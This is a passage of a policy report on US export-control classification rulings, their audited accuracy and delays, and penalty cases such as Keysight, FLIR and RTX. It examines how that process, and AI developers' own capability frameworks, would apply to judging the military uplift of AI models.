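Torres Law's *Preparing Successful Commodity Jurisdictions and CCATS Requests* (2021), a law firm's presentation for exporters, describes Commerce's classification as binding, except on the State Department. Only Commerce has the authority to assign a Commerce entry, so if State rules that the Munitions List doesn't cover the monocular, the firm must still find the right one or ask Commerce to do so.

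A firm that asks for a ruling gets an official answer it can plan around and show to customers. According to State Department guidance, a ruling gives legal certainty and reduces the risk of penalties. A ruling is most useful to a firm with a valuable product, real doubt about its classification, and a reasonable case for a favorable answer.

A firm that doesn't ask avoids the delay and keeps its own reading of the rules, which may well be correct. It also avoids telling several departments who funded the product, who bought it and where it has gone, information that the form's privacy statement allows State to share with other agencies for law enforcement. A firm that has already exported thousands of units without a license may be handing over evidence against itself by filing. The firms with the weakest cases may therefore be the least likely to file. If so, the requests officials see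 are a poor sample of the classifications firms get wrong.

### What an AI version would inherit

Under the January 2025 entry for model weights, a developer could ask Commerce to confirm that the entry didn't cover its model because training had used less computation than it would take to match the most capable published model, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. This test sets a rough baseline, since it exempts a model that is unlikely to offer more than people can already download. But it compares models on general ability, without considering any particular actor or military task. Commerce never enforced the entry, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) formally rescinds the regulations behind it.

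A procedure for military uplift modeled on the jurisdiction request would start with voluntary filing, so the firm would first have to notice a doubt. The monocular's maker can do that by comparing its product with the text of the entry. An AI developer may see no reason for doubt, because it usually doesn't know where foreign weapons programs are stuck. A government agency that does know could ask the developer to file, without saying which program it had in mind. The existing form already lets a firm mark its request as one that a government agency asked for.

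The applicant would also supply most of the facts. There are few other sources for a product's purpose and history, but outsiders can test a model's abilities. A university laboratory with ordinary access to a language model could try drone problems the developer never thought of. The State Department's argument against filings by third parties is therefore weaker for AI models, at least once they are on sale. The laboratory still couldn't test an unreleased model, and it could usually test a released one only with its safeguards in place.

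The government would naturally add what it knows about the baseline when departments consult each other. But a developer that wants to contest the result can't show that officials have underestimated a foreign weapons program if it isn't allowed to see the estimate. Commerce's rules already deal with a similar problem in court by letting the government show classified information to the judge but not to the other side. That protects the secret, but the developer still has to argue against evidence it hasn't seen.

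The government would have to keep the ruling confidential as well as the request. Publishing that the monocular is a defense article does little harm, but if the government published that a certain model gives substantial help with guidance under jamming, militias would learn which model to use. If it kept such rulings secret, though, other developers couldn't learn from them, and the public couldn't judge whether officials were too strict or too lenient.

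Each ruling would cover one item, as described in the request. The request form asks for a model and version number, or a version date for software that has neither. This works for a camera that stays the same for years. But an AI developer may update its model every few weeks, and the baseline for comparison can change too, so a ruling on uplift would need an expiry date.

The permission to keep exporting while waiting for a ruling would be the hardest part to apply to AI models. If State takes three months to decide on the monocular, the firm may have shipped a few hundred that it shouldn't have. A developer that serves its model from its own computers can withdraw it after an unfavorable ruling, though it can't take back what users have already learned. If the developer has published the weights, a later ruling can't undo the release, because people will already have copied them.

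## How accurate and how fast government review has been

A ruling from State or Commerce helps a firm only if it is correct and arrives in time. The fullest public evidence on both points is more than 20 years old. In 2002, GAO audited the classification requests that Commerce completed in fiscal years 1998 to 2001 and the jurisdiction rulings that State issued over most of that period. Commerce's inspector general had examined both procedures a year earlier.

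### Forty referrals out of 12,457

In 1996 the National Security Council told Commerce to refer classification requests to State and Defense if the item was designed or modified for military use, or derived from such an item. The guidance followed a serious mistake in 1995, when Commerce decided that a report on the crash of a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite needed no export license. Commerce later admitted that the report fell under State's control, because the accident had occurred in the rocket, not the satellite. GAO describes what appears to be the same incident and notes that a congressional inquiry found harm to national security.

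To see whether Commerce followed the guidance, GAO's auditors analyzed four years of classification data and read the requests Commerce had referred. They compared 34 unreferred requests with the reasons officials gave for referring others. They also interviewed officials from 31 companies.

Commerce had completed 12,457 requests and referred 40 of them. Of those 40, the departments agreed that State controlled the items in 12 and Commerce controlled the items in 9. Another 18 needed a jurisdiction ruling, and one firm withdrew its request.

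Commerce picked those 40 requests because they looked military or because jurisdiction was unclear, so they were much more likely than the rest to involve defense articles. Commerce also hadn't made a mistake in these cases, since it consulted the other departments before it classified anything. The 12 are therefore not an error rate of 30 percent, and the 40 can't be used to judge how well Commerce handled the other 12,417.

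Among those, GAO found 253 that appeared to meet Commerce's own criteria for referral:

| Requests | What Commerce did | Why they appeared to need referral |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | Returned them and told the firms to seek a jurisdiction ruling | Jurisdiction was in doubt |
| 89 | Returned them and told the firms that State controlled the items | The items were military by definition |
| 37 | Classified the items | The items fell in categories that appear on both lists |
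| 4 | Classified the items | The items had military uses or origins, or unclear jurisdiction |

For the 212 requests in the first two groups, Commerce sent the firm to the right department but didn't tell that department to expect it. Several of these companies never registered with State, although the law requires anyone who makes defense articles to do so. The other 41 requests are more worrying because the firms received a Commerce classification, although GAO did not claim that all 41 classifications were wrong.

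Commerce objected strongly in its letter to GAO, pointing out that it couldn't have misclassified 212 items that it never classified. It also argued that GAO had counted two of the remaining requests twice and that the other 39 classifications were correct. GAO found no duplicates. Commerce warned that a broad reading of "derived from" military items could require it to refer a Barbie walkie-talkie, because Motorola designed the first portable FM two-way radio for the Army. State and Defense officials wanted to see most or all requests. Commerce officials told GAO that they had never met their counterparts to agree on what the key terms meant.

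Commerce was right that 253 is not a count of errors. Its claim that experienced engineers could safely decide what to refer is less convincing. The referral test depended on whether a firm had originally developed an item for military use, but Commerce didn't require firms to state this, so the engineers often didn't know.

### How mistakes came to light

GAO also described several items that Commerce had classified but that seemed to fall under State's jurisdiction. One firm obtained Commerce classifications for products that can analyze data from missile flight tests, then applied to Commerce for licenses to export them. Defense officials reviewing the applications questioned whether Commerce had jurisdiction, and the firm agreed to go to State in future. Two other firms had Commerce classifications for products containing night vision technology, and Defense also objected when it reviewed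 their license applications. Commerce advised one of these firms to seek a jurisdiction ruling, and State was still considering the other's product when GAO reported.

In a fourth case, Commerce classified one firm's explosive detectors under an entry that let the firm ship them to most countries without a license. A competitor selling the same devices under State licenses couldn't deliver as quickly. It told State what the first firm was doing, and State ruled that the detectors were defense articles.

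Commerce maintained that its classification had probably been proper because the departments had jointly approved Commerce's entry for explosive detectors without changing the Munitions List to match. But Commerce had taken part in the jurisdiction review of the detectors and chose not to contest State's ruling. Commerce also complained that GAO refused to identify the cases, but GAO said it had to protect companies' confidential information.

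License applications exposed three of these problems, and a rival company exposed the fourth. About two-thirds of the classifications Commerce issued in those years covered items that generally needed no license for most destinations, so Defense had little chance of seeing them later. Most of the known mistakes involved items that were reviewed a second time, so there may have been many more among the items that weren't.

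### The one random sample

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Commerce Control List and Related Processes Should Be Improved* (2001) describes what appears to be the only check of Commerce's classifications that used a random sample. For a review published in 1999, analysts at a Defense Department agency re-examined 103 items that Commerce had classified, 100 of which the inspector general had chosen at random. The State Department declined to take part.

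The analysts disagreed with Commerce on five items. They thought two should have gone to State for a jurisdiction ruling, and that Commerce had put the other three under the wrong entry in its own list. Commerce accepted one of the five corrections. The analysts could not judge 20 of the randomly selected items because the files contained too little documentation.

If all five disputed items came from the 80 random ones that the analysts could judge, the analysts disagreed with Commerce on about 6 percent of those items. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 14 percent. The two disputes over jurisdiction matter for security despite their small number. The same proportion of the 4,202 items that firms asked Commerce to classify in fiscal 2000, excluding encryption products, would be about 100 items. But that estimate is very rough, and nobody established which department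 was right about the original two.

The Defense agency's deputy director concluded that the two sides agreed in the vast majority of cases but that mistakes were possible, which seems fair. The inspector general planned to repeat the exercise for the 2001 report but gave up because Commerce supplied the data too late.

The report also tested Commerce's argument that more referrals would slow the process down. The 1996 guidance gave State and Defense two working days to respond to a referral, after which Commerce could treat silence as consent. By the inspector general's count, Commerce referred 13 requests to State in fiscal 2000. State answered all 13 on time, and Commerce's final decisions all matched State's advice. Referral could therefore be quick when it was rare, but State would have received about eight requests each working day if Commerce had referred every one that didn't involve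 encryption.

Defense was partly to blame for the lack of consultation. In May 1996 it told Commerce that it didn't want to review military-related requests in advance. It later changed its mind, but as of January 2001 it still hadn't formally withdrawn that waiver.

State also made mistakes when it failed to consult. In April 2000 a firm shipped resin-coated fiber to Belgium for use in F-16 parts, packed in dry ice because it spoils within days at room temperature. Customs officers telephoned State, which wrongly told them that the Munitions List covered the fiber. Customs seized part of the shipment in Dallas and had British authorities hold the rest in London. State reversed itself in June, after the firm had spent nearly $70,000 on lawyers and $10,800 on extra shipping.

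In the same year, State wrongly ruled that a shipment of gun sights to Canada needed a State license, although the exporter already had a valid Commerce license. Customs held the sights for two and a half months. The inspector general learned of both cases only because the exporters had asked Commerce for help, so there may have been others.

### How long firms waited

From fiscal 1998 to 2001, Commerce met its 14-day limit for classification rulings only 13 percent of the time and took a median of 39 days. Officials told GAO that they gave priority to license applications because firms needed licenses to fill customers' orders. They also estimated that about 80 percent of classification requests required extra research, partly because firms had left out technical details.

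Jurisdiction rulings took longer. The 1996 guidance allowed State up to 95 days, including time for the departments to appeal to higher officials if they disagreed. State exceeded that limit in 62 percent of the 802 rulings it issued between October 1997 and May 2001, and the median ruling took 118 days. Much of the delay came from the other departments, which had up to 45 days to send State their recommendations. Commerce took a median of 81 days and Defense 69. Defense had one official running the procedure for much of this period.

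When Commerce and Defense both gave State a recommendation, the two conflicted 35 percent of the time. Those cases took State a median of 51 additional days. Firms generally request a ruling only when they are in doubt, so a fairly high rate of disagreement is unsurprising. Still, these officials applied written criteria to products with known specifications. Officials estimating a model's military uplift, with less evidence and no agreed baseline, would probably disagree more often.

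Figures for completed rulings also leave out requests that were still pending. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that, as of October 2000, 114 jurisdiction requests had been open for more than 95 days. Of these, 42 had been open for over a year, and the oldest for almost five and a half years.

Some of the backlog came from a dispute outside the normal procedure. In March 1999, after a change in the law, commercial satellites and "related items" moved from Commerce's control to State's. The departments couldn't agree on which items were related, so the National Security Council stepped in, and State put 33 jurisdiction requests on hold. The departments announced an agreement in 2001 but were still writing the rules when GAO reported in September 2002. Four companies told GAO that in the meantime they were exporting their space products through State. A fifth was exporting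 through Commerce, on Commerce's advice. Neither department had issued written guidance on what firms with pending requests should do.

A firm could lose business while it waited, even if the eventual ruling was favorable. One company told GAO that it couldn't compete for a large contract in China because State took more than a year to rule on its item. State finally ruled that the item fell under Commerce's jurisdiction, as it did in 36 percent of the cases it decided. Officials from two other companies said the delays had made them reluctant to request another ruling.

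### What changed after the audits

GAO recommended that the departments agree on common criteria for referral and find enough staff to meet their deadlines. Commerce rejected the findings but promised to work on the recommendations. It planned to hire six engineers in fiscal 2002 and asked for money to hire four more the following year.

The government has since worked on several of the underlying problems, though it's hard to tell how much of this was a response to the audits. The detailed definition of "specially designed", the three-department review of certain parts, the printed warning on Commerce's classifications and the web portal for jurisdiction requests all came later. In 2001 the departments were still faxing these requests to one another, and officials sometimes missed the five-day window for a rebuttal because nobody had checked the fax machine.

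These changes should have prevented some mistakes. But no later public audit appears to have rechecked a sample of rulings, so nobody outside the government can say whether accuracy has improved.

### Staff and workload today

The State Department (2026) expects about 300 jurisdiction requests a year, a figure it lowered to match the number it receives. According to its supporting paperwork, three DDTC staff members process them, or about 100 requests each, though Commerce and Defense also supply reviewers. Requests about 30 AI models a year would add only a tenth to the total, but a request about military uplift would require much more work than one about a camera.

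Recent figures on speed cover license applications, not rulings. Commerce processed roughly 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Commerce handled about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023.

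Events in 2025 explain only part of this slowdown. Transport Topics, citing an unnamed source and photographs of an internal document, reports that officials suspended license processing for months early that year. A 43-day government shutdown followed in the autumn. But the average had already reached 60 days in calendar year 2024, so most of the slowdown came before either event. The 2025 average was still below the 90-day statutory benchmark.

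Average processing times for completed applications leave out those still pending. Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, whose members want faster licensing. Two-thirds of the companies that answered had applications pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. Only 31 companies took part, and those with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence that very long waits occur than of how common they are.

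The bureau's latest annual report gives no average time for classification rulings. According to the earlier audits, officials handled license applications before classification requests when they were short of time. If they still do, slower licensing may mean slower rulings too, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

Commerce also lacks a long-term estimate of how many people it needs. It last prepared a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of the plan in the bureau's budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials couldn't explain what happened to it, because the employees who worked on it had left. The officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the annual budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).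 Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a new plan, then said in December 2025 that it didn't intend to respond further. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

New money has gone mostly to work other than license review. From fiscal 2013 to 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security gained 182 funded positions. A new office that protects the supply chain for communications technology received 104 of them and enforcement received 76, while the arm that reviews licenses gained one. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) continued the pattern by requesting 226 positions for enforcement and 19 for specialized engineers. The engineers could still improve technical review substantially if Congress funds the positions and the bureau can fill them.

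Reviewers also work with old software. In March 2024 the head of the bureau, Alan Estevez, told Congress that its licensing system dated from 2006 and its enforcement system from 2008, as reported in Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024). Staff were manually collecting some of the data that lawmakers had requested.

### Review times and the pace of AI releases

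Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many tests of model capability. By its 2026 count, the top position on that index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and a leading model typically kept its place for about seven weeks. Measured against that interval, the review times look like this:

| Type of review | Typical time | Number of seven-week leads |
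|---|---|---|
| Classification ruling, fiscal 1998–2001 | 39 days (median) | 0.8 |
| Jurisdiction ruling, October 1997–May 2001 | 118 days (median) | 2.4 |
| License application, 2025 | 62 days (average) | 1.3 |

If a developer had requested a jurisdiction ruling on the day it released a leading model, and State had worked at its old median pace, two more models would typically have taken the lead before the ruling arrived. A classification ruling would have arrived just before the first of those models took the lead. These comparisons are rough because the data on ruling times are old, and today's times could be shorter or longer.

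A late ruling may still be useful, because a model that is no longer the most capable may stay on sale for months and can still help a militia build a drone. But if a rival releases a better model during the review, the baseline officials started with may be out of date by the time they finish. They would then have to redo part of the work or issue a ruling based on the old baseline.

The seven-week figure also measures general ability. A new leading model might be better at mathematics but no better at guiding a drone, so the old ruling would still hold. Officials could save time by first checking whether a new model does better on the relevant military task.

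### Language models as aids to reviewers

One way to speed up rulings is to give part of the work to AI. In a small 2026 trial, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 descriptions or pictures of items and asked it for the right entry on the Commerce Control List. The model could look up the regulations but had no other special tools.

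IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* calls the results promising. The model combined a list entry with a definition from elsewhere in the regulations, converted units correctly and recognized an Nvidia AI accelerator board from a picture alone. It also identified a controlled chip-making machine from a product name the researcher had mistyped.

The trial did not produce an accuracy rate, and some of the questions were easier than real requests. In one case the model matched the numbers in the description to the limits in a particular entry. In a manufacturer's data sheet, those numbers would appear among dozens of irrelevant ones. IAPS therefore proposes a benchmark that uses realistic documents, covers a wide range of items, includes many borderline cases and tests models from several companies. It also wants Commerce to pilot AI tools that the department is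 already allowed to use for sensitive information, to measure their accuracy and identify their most common errors.

IAPS argues that no errors are acceptable and that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. If so, a model would save no labor unless it were at least as reliable as a licensing officer. This standard is sensible for a model that replaces the officer, though officers make errors too.

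From 1998 to 2001, Commerce's main weakness was failing to notice which requests other departments needed to see. A language model could help in a more modest role, by reading every incoming request and flagging signs of military origin, such as a contract with an army or a part number from a weapons program. An officer would still classify the item. After a false alarm, State would have to do a short review. A missed case would leave Commerce no worse off than before, provided officers didn't start to rely on the model to catch everything.

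Testing even this modest use would require a set of reliable answers, which could be hard to compile from past decisions. Defense's analysts couldn't judge a fifth of the random sample from Commerce's files, and Commerce rejected four of their five corrections. A benchmark built from Commerce's old rulings alone would reward a model for repeating Commerce's mistakes, so State and Defense would need to agree on the answers first.

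## What makes firms classify honestly, and what happens when they do not

Officials never review most classifications, so the system depends on firms having a reason to get them right. A lenient classification usually speeds up sales because the firm has fewer licenses to wait for.

The main benefit of a stricter classification is protection from penalties. Neither department fines a firm for seeking a license it didn't need, so a cautious firm can treat every doubtful product as controlled. It loses sales by doing so, and those losses don't appear in any enforcement record.

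### Liability for honest and dishonest mistakes

Civil liability under both regimes is generally strict, which means the government has to show that the firm broke a rule but not that it meant to. Good faith can still reduce the penalty.

The inflation adjustments of January 2025 set the maximum civil penalty per violation at $1,271,078 for the State Department and $374,474 for Commerce, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Either department can also bar a firm from the trade it controls, which State calls debarment and Commerce calls a denial of export privileges.

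Willful violations of the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Control Reform Act are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Prosecutors must generally prove that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, which is hard when a firm has simply misread a list. They did charge Raytheon in 2024 with conspiring to violate the Arms Export Control Act by willfully failing to make a disclosure, and with conspiring to bribe an official in Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon to Pay Approximately $300 Million*. Raytheon entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company keeps to the terms.

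Firms must generally keep their export records for five years. A firm whose "specially designed" analysis relies on development documents should keep those documents for as long as it sells the product.

### When misclassifying pays

For a firm that knows the right answer and cares only about money, a false classification pays on average when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a false EAR99 classification would bring a firm an extra $5 million and the penalty would be $20 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $2 million, which is $3 million less than the gain. To deter the firm, the chance of detection has to be higher than 25 percent (5 ÷ 20), the point at which the expected penalty equals the gain.

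The condition leaves out debarment, which can matter more than the fine. If a firm that was caught also faced a one-in-ten chance of a debarment that cost it $200 million in lost business, the expected cost of getting caught would double to $40 million and the break-even chance of detection would fall to 12.5 percent. Damage to the firm's reputation would lower that chance further, but delay raises it, since a penalty may arrive years after the sale, when the managers who profited from it have left.

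It also leaves out cases where the firm is honestly unsure. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the lenient classification is wrong. Even if the government were certain to catch the error, the expected penalty would be only $4 million, less than the $5 million gain. This is partly appropriate, because the lenient classification is probably correct. But it means that penalties have the least influence in doubtful cases, and nearly all judgments about military uplift would be doubtful.

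A firm that is unsure of its classification can use the same numbers to decide whether to ask for a ruling. If it asks, it loses the $5 million in the 20 percent of cases where the ruling goes against it, an average loss of $1 million, plus the cost of waiting. If it doesn't ask, it risks the penalty. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $2 million, so the firm should ask only if waiting costs less than $1 million. With a 25 percent chance, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the firm gains nothing by asking, even if the answer comes the same day. Faster rulings therefore help only if firms also think the government is likely enough to catch their mistakes.

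No one knows how often the government catches firms that classify dishonestly. Torres Law's *Noteworthy ITAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* (2022) counts 64 enforcement actions with published documents since 1978, an average of between one and two a year and no more than five in any year. The number of penalties is a poor guide to the chance of detection, because the State Department closes many cases without a penalty.

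### Telling the government first

A firm that discovers it made a mistake can report it voluntarily, and both departments treat disclosure as a reason for leniency. Suppose disclosure would cut the $20 million penalty to $10 million. All else equal, the firm would expect to save money by disclosing only if it thought the government had more than a 50 percent chance of finding the mistake anyway.

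But once the firm discovers the mistake, it can no longer claim an honest error if it keeps exporting, and its managers may face prosecution. If concealment would raise the eventual cost to $60 million, disclosure is cheaper once the chance of detection exceeds 10 ÷ 60, or about 17 percent. An employee who knows about the mistake can report it, and so can a competitor, as happened to the maker of the explosive detectors.

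The State Department can also hold a firm's failure to disclose voluntarily against it. According to Torres Law's *Trade Alert State Department Publishes Third Consent Agreement of the Year*, the department ordered a company called IPI to disclose, then treated the lack of a voluntary disclosure as an aggravating factor. False statements and dealings with a Chinese state-owned corporation also counted against IPI, which paid $850,000.

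### Keysight: a sincere mistake

Keysight Technologies makes electronic test equipment. Its Multi-Emitter Scenario Generation program simulates electronic warfare signals so that customers can test their radar. Keysight classified the program as EAR99. In November 2017 the State Department's policy office questioned that classification and recommended a jurisdiction request, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Lessons for Exporters from DDTC's ITAR Consent Agreement with Keysight Technologies*.

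Keysight filed the request on January 4, 2018, and State ruled against the company on April 27. State decided that the Munitions List covered the software because it was directly related to electronic warfare test sets that were on the list. The ruling took 113 days, close to the 118-day median GAO had found for the years around 2000. While it waited, Keysight exported the software eight more times, to China, Russia, Japan, Israel and Canada.

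After the ruling, Keysight stopped the unlicensed exports, disclosed the earlier ones, and appealed without success. The State Department charged it with 24 violations committed between December 2015 and April 2018. Thirteen of these exports went to China and two to Russia, and the government concluded that those 15 had harmed national security.

Keysight told State that it had acted on a "good faith but misguided belief" that the ITAR didn't apply, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Fines California Company $6.6 Million for ITAR Export Violations* (2021). State nevertheless imposed a $6.6 million penalty, which Keysight agreed to in August 2021 without admitting or denying the charges. State suspended $2.5 million of it on condition that the firm spend that amount on compliance. The maximum penalty was then $1,197,728 per violation, or about $28.7 million for the 24 charges, so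 Keysight's penalty was 23 percent of the maximum.

State counted it against Keysight that the government had raised the problem before the firm did, and that the firm kept exporting during the review, even though State's instructions allow exports to continue. An AI developer that kept selling access to a model during a review would face the same risk if the law worked the same way.

### FLIR: a favorable ruling and a false account

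FLIR Systems, a maker of thermal cameras, broke the law while obtaining a ruling it wanted. In 2013 it asked the State Department to rule that a new uncooled array, the type of heat sensor in the monocular, was not a defense article. Officials had generally considered such arrays military, and they worried that someone could take this one out of a commercial camera and put it in a weapon sight.

BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021) sets out two charges against FLIR, both for inaccurate or incomplete statements to the government. The first concerned FLIR's claim to officials that an encrypted "handshake" would make the array useless outside its own camera hardware. In October 2013, BIS asked the firm to verify that the array could operate only with that hardware, and a senior compliance representative confirmed it. FLIR never developed a working handshake, and it later produced cameras without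 one.

The second charge concerned the array's purpose. In its request, FLIR described the array as designed for smartphones, with a "commercial-only focus". But FLIR had considered other markets in internal presentations since December 2012, more than three months before the request. In September 2013, while officials were still reviewing the array, FLIR took a pre-production camera containing it to a defense trade show in London. State ruled in FLIR's favor that December. FLIR then made its first sale of cameras with the array to a Norwegian defense customer, for use in very small reconnaissance drones.

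The government learned of the false statements several years later, when FLIR disclosed them. It reviewed the ruling and upheld it in December 2018, despite continued concerns about what FLIR had said. The array may therefore have belonged on the Commerce list all along, but FLIR had still committed an offense by misleading the officials who had to decide.

FLIR admitted the allegations, paid $307,922 and agreed to two internal audits. BIS (2021) called the violation "egregious" when it announced the settlement, but the payment was equal to the fixed maximum for a single violation, or half the maximum for two. This may be because BIS's penalty guidelines at the time set the starting penalty at up to half the maximum for an egregious violation that the firm had disclosed itself.

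The handshake has a counterpart in the filters on AI models. A developer that wants a lenient ruling might tell officials that its filters stop a model from answering questions about weapons. Officials can check that claim if they have access to the model with its filters running. In FLIR's case, the Defense Department asked for details of the handshake and received a white paper that made it look finished, but a working sample would have been better evidence.

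The EAR also treat a firm's statements to the government as continuing in effect, so the firm must correct them in writing as soon as it learns that a material fact has changed. This duty would suit AI models, because a developer may weaken or replace a filter months after describing it to officials.

In February 2026 the company's successor, Teledyne FLIR, agreed to pay $1 million over 19 alleged violations between 2017 and 2024, which it had also disclosed voluntarily, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). Some of these came from a valuation error. The EAR cover many foreign-made products only if controlled US parts make up more than a certain share of their value, and the firm supplies the figures for this test. According to BIS, the company had undervalued two types of its own parts, so it wrongly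 concluded that the cameras containing them were outside the regulations.

### RTX: errors that spread through a company

RTX, one of the largest US defense contractors, agreed in August 2024 to pay a $200 million penalty for 750 violations of the State Department's export rules. It was the largest standalone penalty the department had ever imposed under those rules. RTX told investors that most of the disclosures behind the case resulted from old jurisdiction and classification errors at companies it had acquired or merged with. Other violations involved employees who carried laptops with controlled data to Russia, Iran and Lebanon, or who broke the terms of licenses.

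Many of the errors came from Rockwell Collins, an aerospace firm that joined the group in 2018. According to Export Compliance Daily's *RTX Gets Record $200M Penalty for Unauthorized Exports, Misclassifications* (2024), which quotes State's charging letter, the firm had misread the ITAR definition of "specially designed". It classified defense articles as items under Commerce's jurisdiction and sent their technical data to China without licenses.

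Some of that data helped Rockwell Collins buy printed wiring boards from Chinese manufacturers. The company had assumed the boards were EAR99, but they were defense articles. Thousands of them went into US and allied military equipment, including Air Force One, before the company told its customers where the boards came from. In a related set of exports, JD Supra reports, staff had relied on a 2015 memo about possible commercial uses for some radio circuit cards, but those uses never materialized.

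Raytheon, which merged into RTX in 2020, made similar mistakes with parts for missiles and bombs. Its engineers classified hardware without specific guidance on the "specially designed" test until May 2018. At another part of the group, instructions written before 2017 didn't explain how to apply the release for parts equivalent to those in unlisted products. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *RTX* reports these details and quotes State's finding that trade compliance leaders at Raytheon knew about some of the failures and didn't take appropriate measures to limit the damage.

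The errors lasted from about 2014 to 2023. They came to light mainly because RTX brought Rockwell Collins into its own compliance program, checked the old classifications and filed disclosures. RTX made 113 disclosures, covering conduct between August 2017 and September 2023. The case is good evidence that an internal check can find mistakes the government has missed, but weaker evidence that a firm will then stop making them. State noted that RTX kept discovering violations, and in some cases committing them, after it had taken corrective action. Two RTX predecessors had also already completed settlements with State, United Technologies in 2016 and Raytheon in 2018.

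The State Department suspended half of the $200 million penalty on condition that RTX spend it on compliance (U.S. Department of State, 2024). It did not debar the company, citing its voluntary disclosure, cooperation and new compliance measures. Debarment would also have been awkward for a government that buys RTX's missiles and fighter engines, although the department did not give this as a reason. The threat of debarment is probably less credible for a supplier the government needs, and a few leading AI developers may be in that position.

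RTX also had to review, within 15 months, the classification of everything its defense businesses make, and Keysight had to do the same within 12 months. Even when a firm has misclassified its products for years, the government has the firm classify them again, under closer supervision.

### What the penalties suggest about deterrence

Honeywell sent controlled engineering drawings to suppliers in China and elsewhere without licenses, and disclosed this in 2015. It told the State Department in 2016 that it had tightened its procedures, then disclosed a second series of violations in 2018. Torres Law reports a penalty of $13 million for 34 violations.

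| Firm and year | Department | Violations | Penalty | Average per violation | Disclosed voluntarily? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keysight, 2021 | State | 24 | $6.6 million | $275,000 | Not credited as voluntary |
| Honeywell, 2021 | State | 34 | $13 million | $382,000 | Yes |
| RTX, 2024 | State | 750 | $200 million | $267,000 | Yes |
| FLIR, 2021 | Commerce | 2 | $307,922 | $154,000 | Yes |
| Teledyne FLIR, 2026 | Commerce | 19 | $1 million | $53,000 | Yes |

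The average penalty per violation is a poor way to measure any discount for voluntary disclosure. The averages show no clear discount, since Honeywell disclosed voluntarily and still paid more per violation than Keysight. But State chooses how many violations to charge, and it charged RTX with fewer because the company had cooperated. A firm that discloses may therefore be charged with fewer violations instead of paying less for each one. The cases also differ in seriousness, and the table omits mistakes that State resolved without a penalty.

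The totals are small for some of these companies. RTX's $200 million was roughly 0.3 percent of its 2023 sales of about $69 billion. The cost of reviewing thousands of classifications under an outside compliance officer may have been a heavier burden. The cases don't show how much each firm gained from its error, so they can't be used to test the deterrence condition. They suggest that deliberate cheating is only part of the problem. Keysight believed its own classification, and many of RTX's errors came from engineers who had misunderstood the rules. Higher fines might have persuaded these companies to spend more on checking, but fines alone wouldn't have helped an engineer interpret the definition.

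### How AI developers judge their own models

AI developers already make a comparable judgment about their own models. They publish policies, called frameworks, that set capability thresholds and describe what they will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's thresholds include "High" and the more severe "Critical". In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a report on the model's tests and risks. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

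A precautionary finding lets the developer apply stronger safeguards without first proving that the model has crossed the threshold. The monocular's maker does much the same if it treats its camera as a defense article while waiting for a ruling. OpenAI's two decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes choose the stricter answer, even though it brings costs and restrictions. But the public can't compare them with cases in which a developer quietly decided that a model fell just below a threshold.

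Anthropic's judgments are closer to judgments of military uplift. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic has found that its models reach CB-1 but not CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model hadn't crossed CB-2.

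Those two statements are compatible, because a model could speed up a capable team's work without enabling the team to create a novel weapon. But the conclusion depends on where Anthropic drew the line and how it interpreted its test results. Someone who disagreed could dispute either, but would have no legal text to cite and no government department to appeal to.

The main difference from export self-classification is that an AI developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether the model passes them, and it can revise the threshold later. The monocular's maker decides whether its camera fits a government description of night-vision equipment, but it can't change the description if the result is inconvenient. Keysight's classification was wrong because it conflicted with a list that Keysight didn't control. Under a developer framework, an equally mistaken judgment might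 be hard to identify.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 shows how much a developer can settle through wording. It defines High biological and chemical capability partly by comparison with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is easier to test against than one that changes with every release, but it doesn't measure what the model adds to what an actor can do today. A model might count as High because it greatly improves on the tools of 2021, yet give little uplift over a rival model that anyone can already download.

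Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a threshold for conventional weapons. The 2025 OpenAI framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's CB thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. A developer could therefore follow its framework faithfully without measuring how much a model would help a militia build a drone. Both companies' usage policies prohibit customers from developing weapons, but these policies govern customers' conduct and don't require the company to make that measurement.

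### What a wrong judgment costs under state AI law

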